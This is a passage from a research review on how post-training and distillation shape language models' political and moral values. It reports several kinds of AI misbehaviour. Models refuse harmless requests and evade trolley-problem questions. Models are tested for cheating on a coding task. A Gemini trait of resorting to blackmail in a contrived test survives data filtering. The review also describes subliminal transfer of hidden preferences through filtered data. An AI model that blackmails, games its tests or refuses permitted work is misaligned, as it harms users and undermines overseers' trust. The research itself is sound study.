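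Bhatia and colleagues suspected that so little changed because of the data rather than the methods. They estimated the stance of both answers in each pair and found that in most pairs the stances were nearly the same, and the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. In the formula above, supporting and opposing answers then receive similar rewards, so the best solution leaves their shares roughly as they were after SFT.

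### What happens when the answers disagree

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled the supporting answer as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. The table gives the average change in the preferred stance across all eleven topics, calculated from their results.

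| SFT data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| WildChat | oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Alpaca | support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

The WildChat figures are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The Alpaca figures are identical to the last digit for that model and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One set is almost certainly a copying error, so it's unclear which model the Alpaca figures describe.

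Preference training can clearly change expressed values if the preferred answers consistently favour one side. For immigration, DPO raised the WildChat-trained Llama's support by 0.53 in one direction and its opposition by 0.46 in the other. (Bhatia and colleagues at one point label the 0.46 as support, but their full results list it under opposition, with support down by 0.06.)

They conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already takes but moves only partway towards one it rarely takes. Immigration fits this reasonably well, and so do several topics for Qwen. Abortion doesn't fit for Llama, because DPO raised the share of answers opposing it by 0.90. The model must therefore have opposed abortion in at most a tenth of its answers before DPO and in at least nine-tenths afterwards.

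DPO can go this far because its loss has no minimum when the same side wins every comparison. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' probabilities widens. In that case, the reference model sets where training starts but doesn't limit how far the model moves, which depends on the number and size of the training steps.

Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for DPO, twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO. They attribute PPO's weak effect on the WildChat-trained model to its KL penalty, and SimPO's to its fixed margin. Both explanations are plausible, but the lower learning rate could also account for part of the difference. Their results show what each method did with commonly used settings, and are weaker evidence of how the methods themselves differ.

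PPO had a larger effect after Alpaca, lowering support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 0.53. This also suggests that the KL penalty isn't the whole explanation. The effect may be larger because PPO learns only from answers the model produces during training. If the model mostly refuses, the reward model has few opinions to compare. An Alpaca-trained model takes a position more often, so PPO has more to reinforce.

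Papers also disagree about the role of β in DPO. Bhatia and colleagues write that smaller values keep the model closer to the SFT version, and report that their tests confirm this. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a separate β for each preference pair, describes β the same way. In the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, however, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT version, so smaller values let the model move further. *TPO* (2024), which covers another variant of DPO, follows this standard reading.

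The derivation and the experimental results could both be right, because the derivation describes where training would eventually end, while an experiment stops after a limited number of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the size of each DPO update is proportional to β, so a model with a very small β is free to move far but learns extremely slowly. This explanation still needs testing, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale small updates and would cancel much of the effect. Until then, a developer's choice of β is weak evidence of how far its model's values moved.

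### Gemini with and without the later stages

Most of these experiments use small models and public data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a related comparison with much larger models in an informal 2026 update, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*. The team trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only on Gemini's own SFT data, then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through the later training stages, including reinforcement learning.

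The tests covered several kinds of safety behaviour. In one, the models faced dilemmas in a single prompt, and an automated rater judged whether they made the wrong decision and whether they realised it was a test. Others measured how often the models refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often they complied with harmful ones. In a programming task, the models had to speed up an algorithm, and the rater checked whether they cheated. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts from AI Studio, Google's platform for developers.

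The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" results, which the team hadn't expected. The team attributes this to the combination of pretraining and SFT. It warns against extending the finding to other companies' models and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. Many of the problems the raters flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms.

None of the tests asked about religion, abortion or politics. The refusal test comes closest to measuring expressed values, since refusals affect whether a user gets an opinion. The Gemini results are useful evidence that SFT can largely determine a commercial model's general behaviour, but later training could still have changed Gemini's answers to a values survey.

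### Measurements on open models' checkpoints

Some developers of open models publish a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each training stage. The main examples are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the related Tülu models. Anyone can test these checkpoints, and the training data are also public.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3: the base model, the SFT and DPO versions, and the final Instruct model. They used 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare. They combined six versions of each statement, including paraphrases and a negation, with twelve prompts and sampled every combination 30 times, which gave 2,160 answers per statement.

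The checkpoints leaned the same way on all eight policy areas and differed only in how strongly. The base model already favoured a larger welfare state and environmental protection, for instance, though two of its eight positions weren't statistically significant. The large number of answers probably helped to reveal weak leans, which a base model's incoherent replies would hide in a smaller test such as Rozado's.

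The post-training data lean further left than the pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues found 1.8 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the main pretraining collection. The ratio was 6.3 in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and 4.5 in the preference-training (DPO) data, though political documents were rarer in both. The balance of support and opposition in the data also correlated strongly with the models' positions, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.96 for the OLMo checkpoints.

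These correlations are based on only eight policy areas and can't show which training stage a position came from. All the datasets have the same general slant, so a model's positions would correlate with the SFT data even if it had learned them entirely in pretraining. But the results suggest that SFT doesn't always set the direction of a model's values. In OLMo 3, it seems mainly to have strengthened an existing lean.

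Changes are larger in tests of priorities. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) presents situations in which two social roles make competing demands, and identifies the values behind the model's choice. In OLMo 2's base model, benevolence accounted for 37% of the results on family conflicts. SFT raised that share to 64%, and the later stages raised it to 83% in the final Instruct version. On work conflicts, SFT raised the share for security from 55% to 82%, and the later stages lowered it to 78%.

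Attitudes to risk also seem to depend mainly on SFT. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which studies how models choose between gambles, suggests that SFT may be the main source of the difference between OLMo 3's Instruct and Think versions.

The findings are less consistent for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. It matters here because a more sycophantic release will express different values to different users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested it with questions on politics, philosophy and language research. The average sycophancy score for OLMo 3 7B rose from 71.6 in the base model to 79.6 after SFT, then to only 81.8 after DPO. By contrast, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that DPO caused the sharpest rise in the larger OLMo 3.1 32B, where a measure of agreement with the user's stated view went from +19 to +42.

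Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, offer a way to understand such differences. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models on 240 short moral scenarios. In one, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", so every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

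Most models already deferred to the user's opinion before post-training began. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of a user's contrary opinion on the chance that the model changed its verdict rose from 0.24 to 0.59 late in pretraining, when the developers added text containing instructions. Between a base model and its final release, the effect typically changed by only 0.11, in either direction.

The specific questions on which a model gave in to pressure changed much more. Huang and Cai measured how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the final model's pattern across the 240 accounts, beyond what the final model's behaviour without pressure would predict. A value of 0 means the earlier pattern adds nothing, and 1 means it predicts the final pattern perfectly. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. The base models of three lines they examined closely, including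 this one, scored at most 0.15.

The jump from 0.53 to 0.92 means DPO changed the pattern considerably, even allowing for the fact that a later checkpoint will resemble the final model more. For OLMo 3 Think, the corresponding figures were 0.89 and 0.91, so SFT had already produced nearly all of the final pattern. Two versions from the same base can therefore differ in which stage matters most. The Gemini comparison could also have missed changes of this kind, because two models can refuse or misbehave equally often but on different prompts.

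### Can different data explain the conflict?

In both the older and newer findings, post-training can change expressed values, but the stage responsible differs. The content of the data probably explains much of this difference. If the preferred answers in OpenAI's early comparisons took different positions from the rejected ones, preference training could have moved opinions a long way, as DPO did in the synthetic experiment, but if the answers differed mainly in style, it would have changed opinions little. Santurkar and colleagues note that the data behind OpenAI's production models aren't public, so outsiders can't check.

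Developers of openly partisan models rely on this contrast. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates negotiations between political parties, first used SFT to teach a model to speak as a party. Its developers then used DPO to favor partisan answers over neutral or opposing ones, because they expected the SFT model to return to neutral, encyclopedic answers under pressure.

Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT gave small models their values, but the answers in the SFT data came from models that had already been through OpenAI's post-training. GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's answers, and text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's. Santurkar and colleagues had attributed text-davinci-003's liberal lean and extreme certainty to human feedback. Human feedback could therefore have created some of the values that SFT passed on to the small models. The experiment shows at which stage the small models acquired their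 values, but not how those values originated.

Different data can't account for all of the disagreement between studies. The two studies of sycophancy in OLMo models disagree about SFT and DPO, and they use different questions and models of different sizes. Ceron and colleagues found that the direction of OLMo 3's political leaning was already present in the base model, which doesn't fit a simple account in which either SFT or feedback sets a model's values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this some support. It found that base models' internal states already distinguish moral concerns, and that post-training selectively alters these distinctions rather than creating them. However, a model can recognise a moral concern internally without giving it much weight in its answers.

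A cleaner test of preference training would start from an SFT model that had learned to answer questions without picking up opinions. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) tried to build one. It took 50,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data, used a judge model to remove those that touched on any of 66 listed values, and trained a model on 19,748 of the rest. Training such a model further on a company's real preference data would show how much those data change the values it expresses.

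## How do the training data, the order of stages and distillation shape the result?

Real post-training data contain conflicting opinions. One example answer may defend the death penalty while another opposes it, and usually nobody has decided what the balance should be. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set the balance themselves to study what models learn from such mixtures.

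They started from OpinionQA, the collection of Pew poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues used. They kept the questions where the most common answers from two groups of Americans fell on opposite sides of the scale. They did this for three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), college graduates and people with no more than a high school education (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104). They put half of the questions into the training data, each in 25 rewordings, and used the other half to test whether a lean would spread to questions the models had never trained on.

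For each pair of groups, the team built eleven datasets from the same questions, varying the share of examples that favored the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In SFT, the share determined how often the model was trained to imitate the first group's answer rather than the second's. In DPO, every training pair contained both groups' answers, and the share determined how often the first group's was marked as better. In GRPO, the model answered each question eight times, and a random draw weighted by the share picked the group whose answer earned the reward.

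All paths began with SFT because the base models couldn't use the answer format. They picked the first option on about 95% or more of the questions. In the longer paths, every stage except the last used balanced data, so most models had no strong preference when the last stage began.

The agreement score measures which group a trained model sides with:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

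Here p is the share of the training data that reflects the first group's opinion, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test questions on which the model's answer matches the first and the second group. A score of 0.5 means equal agreement with both. The amplification score compares the model's lean with that of its data:

$$\mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Agr}(p) - p, & p > 0.5 \\ p - \mathrm{Agr}(p), & p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

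In an invented example, 70% of the data reflect Democrats' answers, and the trained model sides with Democrats on 90% of the questions where it sides with either party. The amplification is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If the model sided with Democrats on only 60% of those questions, the amplification would be −0.1, and the model would still lean towards Democrats, but less than its data.

### Which paths exaggerate the majority

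The table shows the amplification for each path in percentage points, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results and averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The average cannot exceed 25, because no model can side with a group more than 100% of the time.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
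| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |

On questions the training covered, the models leaned further than their training data did in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and path. Mixing in five times as many general knowledge questions didn't remove the effect, and neither did starting from models that had already been through ordinary post-training.

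On the other questions, the lean was weaker than in the data but still present. Agreement rose mainly as the mixture went from 30% to 70%, then levelled off. Party opinions spread to new questions more than the opinions of the two education groups did. A developer whose data lean slightly to one side could therefore produce a model with a strong lean on the topics in the data and a mild one elsewhere.

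Part of the amplification comes from the scoring method, which counts only the option the model rates most probable. Suppose 60% of the data favour one group, and a model reproduces that mixture exactly, giving 60% probability to that group's answer on every question. Its top answer then always matches that group, so its agreement score is 1.0. A chat product that samples from the model's probabilities would show users that group's answer closer to 60% of the time.

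Liu and colleagues checked this by comparing the models' full answer distributions with those of the two groups. Amplification fell for every path, most for SFT, but stayed positive, so the general finding holds. The ranking of the paths, however, partly depends on which score is used.

The order of stages also matters, as the two paths that use all three methods differ considerably. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO learns only from differences within each set of eight answers. An answer with reward r is reinforced according to its advantage:

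$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

If all eight answers choose the same option, they earn almost the same reward, and the model learns little from them. DPO makes a model very sure of its answers even when the data are balanced, so in a GRPO stage that follows it, the eight answers rarely include two different options. If this is right, the last path in the table amplifies least because the model has less to learn from in the final stage. The models were close to balanced when that stage began, and it still gave them a clear lean, though on average the lean was only slightly stronger than that of the data.

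Training the models to reason before answering removed most of the amplification. GPT-5.4 wrote a short rationale for each answer in the SFT and DPO data, and the models learned to write their own before choosing. Their agreement then roughly matched the mixture, so they picked up the lean without exaggerating it. On questions outside the training data, their lean followed the mixture even less closely than it did without reasoning.

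A more serious problem is that the models partly learned to answer a given question with a certain option number, whatever the text beside it, instead of learning an opinion. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, models trained mostly on one group's answers usually sided more with the other group. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of training, much more for the longer paths than for SFT alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how each training method handles conflicting examples, but weaker evidence of how an assistant's written opinions would change.

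### Removing an old preference

A developer often starts from a model that already has a political lean, and may want to remove it. To see which methods can do this, Liu and colleagues took eleven versions of Llama, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one further on every mixture.

A second round of SFT brought all eleven versions to equal agreement with the two parties when between 40% and 60% of the new data were Democratic. After DPO, the version originally trained only on Republican answers still sided with Republicans when 60% of the preferred answers were Democratic. It became neutral at 70% and sided with Democrats from 80%. GRPO never changed that version's side, even when only Democratic answers earned a reward.

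The loss functions explain much of this. Let q be the probability that the model gives the Democratic answer to a question with two options. If a share p of the SFT examples use that answer, the average loss is

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at q = p. The model's old preference doesn't appear in the formula, so balanced data pull every model towards 50%.

DPO, by contrast, measures everything relative to the model it starts from. If a share p of the pairs prefer the Democratic answer, the loss is smallest when the odds of that answer are

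$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where β is DPO's penalty setting. With balanced data, the factor is 1 and the best solution is the starting model, lean included. Liu and colleagues used a β of 0.1, which gives a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, when 60% of the pairs are Democratic, and about 4,800 when 70% are. Suppose (the figure is invented) that the old odds of a Democratic answer were 1 to 1,000. The first factor would raise its probability to about 5% and the second to about 83%, so the model would change sides somewhere between the two mixtures. This is close to what happened, although real training may stop before it reaches the best solution.

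If a model always gives the Republican answer, GRPO never has a Democratic one to reward. All eight sampled answers earn the same reward, so training doesn't change the model's answer.

The contrast may be partly due to the learning rate, which was forty times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. That would make it easier for SFT to overwrite what the model had already learned. Combining DPO and GRPO made an earlier lean especially hard to remove. When the stages ran in the order SFT, DPO, GRPO, no final mixture could restore balance for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions.

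These results add a second reason why preference training on common datasets changes little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in most pairs take nearly the same stance. The DPO formula shows that even pairs with opposing stances leave a model's stance unchanged if the preferences are evenly split. But a slight imbalance among such pairs could have a large effect, since at the same β a 55 to 45 split would multiply the odds of the favored stance by about 7 if training converged.

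Models with the same survey score may also respond differently to further training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on just 40 examples of the opposing party's answers, then tested them on different questions. Among models that sided with Democrats after three stages of training, those that had also started out siding with Democrats changed 28% of their Democratic answers to Republican ones, while those that had started out siding with Republicans changed 83%.

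### Distillation without opinion questions

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a student model picks up a teacher's lean when the training data contain no opinions. They chose pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers that leaned in opposite directions. In one pair, the teachers agreed with Democrats 72% and 26% of the time. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Three smaller base models then learned to reproduce the answers.

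The preference gap is the student's agreement score with one teacher minus its agreement score with the opposing teacher. This cancels out anything the two teachers have in common. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. "Covered" refers to the teachers' training, since the students never trained on the opinion questions.

| Model | Covered questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
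| Llama 3.1 8B (teachers) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The gaps between the students are in the same direction as the teachers' gap, but they are small. On the covered questions, they are 2% to 9% as large. A gap of 3.6 points on the party questions means the two students differ on about four questions in a hundred.

Each student's average comes from 45 pairs of models, which helps with noise. When Liu and colleagues repeated the opinion training with different random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by around 4 points. If the students vary as much and the pairs are independent, the standard error of an average gap is

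$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 4}{\sqrt{45}} \approx 0.8$$

points. The gaps for Llama and OLMo would then be well beyond chance, but Qwen's would be doubtful. The pairs share teachers, so the true errors are probably larger.

A habit of choosing certain option numbers could also explain part of the gap. On the common-sense test, which has numbered options, opposing teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". The largest difference was between teachers trained on the religion questions with SFT and then GRPO. Religion was also the topic that transferred most strongly to students, and SFT then GRPO was the training path with the strongest transfer. A student that has learned to avoid "1" will look more evangelical on a survey where evangelicals' answers tend to have higher numbers.

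This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared with the general knowledge test, whose options have letters, and with the mathematics test, where the students learned from full written solutions. Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume that task data from a model is neutral in its values. The evidence supports that as a precaution, though the students in this experiment picked up little of the lean.

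### Subliminal learning

Other researchers have found much stronger transfer from data that look even less meaningful. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loves owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, this student often named the owl. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and reported that with number lists it requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

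One proposed explanation is that a model's tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated tokens more likely, including particular numbers. A student that learns to produce those numbers then becomes more likely to produce "owl" as well. If these links differ from model to model, a student with a different base model would learn the numbers without becoming more likely to produce "owl".

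The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when training updated all of the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

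Feng and colleagues confirmed that full fine-tuning on 25,800 number lists had almost no effect. The student named the cat, its teacher's favourite, in 3% of its answers, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest LoRA add-on. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. This matters because developers can generate far more than 25,800 examples from an older model.

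Most attempts to transfer a trait to a student with a different base model from the teacher's have failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports attempts to transfer a preference for cats, dogs or tigers from OLMo to Qwen and from Qwen to OLMo. No student's preference rose much above its level before training, and several fell below it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary instructions unrelated to counting, and students were trained on its answers. A student with the same base model became 16.8 points better at counting letters, while a student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.8% it scored without training.

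The rule has exceptions. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer of an animal preference from Qwen to Llama. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examines models that differ only in the random seed for their data or their initial weights. The strength of a teacher's preference explained 12 to 44% of the variation in how teachers ranked by transfer, which suggests that some signal passes between models this closely related.

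Feng and colleagues also discuss phantom transfer, a related effect that comes closer to values. A teacher model that favours something like Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions. Filters remove every answer that refers to the favoured subject, including subtle hints that a judge model flags. Students trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, even when their base model differs from the teacher's. Later work found faint traces in those answers that people and judge models can often recognise, so this may be ordinary learning from weak evidence.

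*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes come to prefer something similar to what their teacher prefers, rather than the same thing. If values transfer this way too, checking a new model only for its teacher's known biases could miss a related one.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Liu and colleagues' results seem at first to suggest that the transfer doesn't depend on hidden patterns that only closely related models share. None of their student models had the same base model as the teachers. Llama 3.2 3B is related to Llama 3.1 8B, and the other two students come from different families. If the transfer depended on such patterns, the Llama student should have shown a larger gap on the covered questions than OLMo, but OLMo's gap was larger.

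The results most likely differ because the studies measured different things. Cloud and colleagues removed everything but numbers from the training data, whereas Liu and colleagues' students learned from answers to real questions, including full mathematical solutions. Such answers can carry habits that any model can pick up, like a preference for certain options or phrasings. The size of the effect also fits this explanation, since a few points of transfer across model families are consistent with the weak effect from Qwen to Llama and could easily go undetected in a small study of animal preferences.

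Liu and colleagues' result is therefore evidence of a small leak through ordinary task data, and doesn't refute the claim about shared base models. Adding a student built on the teachers' base, Llama 3.1 8B, could test whether hidden patterns play a part. If they do, its gap should be much larger than those of the other three students. Testing all the students with the options in reverse order would show how much of the gap comes from option numbers.

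### Why filtering the data fails

A developer that trains a new model on an older model's answers might try to filter out examples that show an unwanted trait. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had traced most of Gemini's safety behaviour to pretraining and SFT, reports in its next update that this filtering works surprisingly badly.

The team studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT. It expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, expresses doubt that the year is 2026 when it summarises recent documents, and resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

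To find the source of these traits, the team took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash separately on several sets of answers to them. One set was the original OLMo data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the original OLMo answers, and results with the Chinese models' answers followed a similar pattern. The prompts and base model were the same each time, so the difference must come from the teacher's answers.

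Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to OLMo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. So not every trait comes from the teacher. The team isn't sure whether this one comes from Gemini's prompts or from answers that occur only with those prompts.

For date confusion, the team picked out the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. Dropping them from the Gemini data had almost no effect on the student's tendency to doubt the date, but replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's on those prompts removed it. The same two changes to 540 role-play prompts had the same effects on blackmail.

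Replacing the date examples has a different effect from dropping them, probably because a replacement shows the student another way to respond. When the examples are missing, the student still has to respond to dates, so it generalises from thousands of other Gemini answers. The team can't say whether it infers a whole character from those answers or learns from milder cases that the filter missed.

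Very little data can be enough to pass a trait to a student model. In one test, the team trained the student on OLMo's answers to all but 89 prompts, which were mostly harmful requests that at least one of the two models refused. Using Gemini's answers for those 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased the student's rate of blackmail.

The team sees its results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initial weights. The students also didn't simply copy their teachers, since they showed less date confusion but more blackmail.

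None of the three traits is a position on religion, politics or morality, so it is uncertain whether opinions behave the same way. If they do, removing the political questions would not stop a new model trained on an older model's answers from inheriting the older model's politics. The developer would need to keep those questions and get the answers from another source, such as people or a model with a different political leaning. Surveying the teacher before training would also help, since the students' scores generally moved toward their teachers' scores.

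Distillation can therefore either cause value shifts or limit them. Reusing the same teacher carries old values into the new release even if the base model changes, but a new teacher may cause a shift even if the developer keeps every prompt the same. Values can also pass between companies' models. OLMo 3 was trained on answers from Alibaba's QwQ and from DeepSeek R1, so it wouldn't be surprising if its opinions resembled theirs.

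When models are trained on earlier models' output over many generations, a political lean can grow, shrink or reverse without anyone choosing it, so the last model may not resemble the first teacher. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small base model on tweets by US senators and had it write new ones. They added these to the data along with fresh human tweets, trained another base model on the mixture, and repeated this for 20 generations. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing starting points both became more moderate, as neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones. But a moderately left-wing lean grew, and a moderately right-wing one became left-wing. The models had only one to two billion parameters and went through no preference training, so the direction of the shift may well differ in commercial models.

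## Does training a model to reason change its values?

Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO can give a model opinions by rewarding them. Reasoning training mostly rewards correct answers in mathematics and code rather than opinions, so any change in a model's expressed values would be a side effect.

A reasoning model may express different values from an ordinary model because its training changed those values, or because it works through a question before answering. Comparisons between the two kinds of model tend to mix these effects, since a reasoning model has had the training and normally also reasons before it answers.

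### Did reasoning make ChatGPT more utilitarian?

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) tests two OpenAI models on two well-known dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian would accept the one death in both cases.

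Pfeffer and colleagues sent each question 1,000 times to GPT-4o and 1,000 times to o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. When asked about pushing the man, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. The researchers wondered whether more logical models favor utilitarian calculations because personal rights are harder to put into numbers. They used only one wording for each dilemma and called for a much larger study.

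*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so the reasoning models were o3-mini and o3. Himmelreich then reworded the questions and tried each wording 100 times. One wording described the scene instead of naming the dilemma, and another asked whether the act was "morally permissible". The table gives the percentage of answers that approved of sacrificing one person.

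| Model | Lever, original | Lever, described | Lever, "permissible" | Push, original | Push, described | Push, "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

With both new wordings, all four models nearly always approve of pulling the lever, and the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappears. With the original wording, 69% of GPT-4o's answers were refusals or evasions. Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o had scored low because a request for personal advice triggered refusals, not because the model objected to pulling the lever.

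But refusals can't be the whole explanation. Of the clear answers GPT-4o gave Pfeffer and colleagues, 43% were "no". When Himmelreich asked "Should you pull the lever?" instead of "Should I", GPT-4o almost always gave a clear answer, and 59% of the time it was "no". The wording therefore affected both how often GPT-4o gave a clear answer and what that answer was. Either way, the original gap is poor evidence that reasoning had an effect. GPT-4, which isn't a reasoning model, had already been consistently utilitarian in the experiment by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim.

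Himmelreich also cites GPT-4o mini as a model that doesn't reason and still approved of pulling the lever every time. This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o mini also said yes 91% of the time in another version of the question, where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone.

The footbridge claim is better supported. When the prompt described the scene, o3-mini approved of pushing the man in 71% of its answers and o3 in 43%, while neither non-reasoning model ever approved. But when the prompt used the word "permissible", GPT-4o mini approved far more often than either reasoning model. On the original prompt, o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time and o3 55%, so the original experiment could hardly measure their positions.

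Two other shifts in the replication did not come from adding reasoning. On the same footbridge prompt, o1-mini approved 40.1% of the time and its closest successor, o3-mini, approved 3.4% of the time, while refusals rose from 33.1% to 88.5%. The same fixed version of GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 30% of its answers on 5 March 2026 but 14% on 14 March. The rate had stayed at 30% throughout the first session, so Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model.

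### Reasoning models and their closest relatives

A comparison of two models built on the same base removes one source of confusion. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared DeepSeek's V3 and R1, along with pairs from other companies, in economic games. In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to put their money into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and splits it equally. A player who contributes an amount c therefore changes their own payoff by

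$$-c + \frac{2c}{4} = -\frac{c}{2}$$

Contributing always costs the player money, even though all four players do better if everyone contributes. V3 contributed in 23 of 100 trials and R1 in none. In another game, where the model could share money with a player who had no say, V3 gave away 49% on average and R1 28%. Other pairs differed more in how often they contributed. GPT-4o contributed in 96 trials and OpenAI's o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 and its "Thinking" version in 2.

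These may not be differences in values. If the aim is to earn as much as possible in a single round, the game has a correct answer, and reasoning training rewards finding correct answers. A reasoning model may therefore treat the game as a problem to solve. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) gives this reading some support. Three newer reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners but only 18% with extortionate ones. The same models always cooperated in a game where cooperation was also the best choice for the player, while models without reasoning sometimes failed to.

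On the other hand, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models free-rode more than ordinary models, and earned less, in games where players could join an institution that punishes free-riders.

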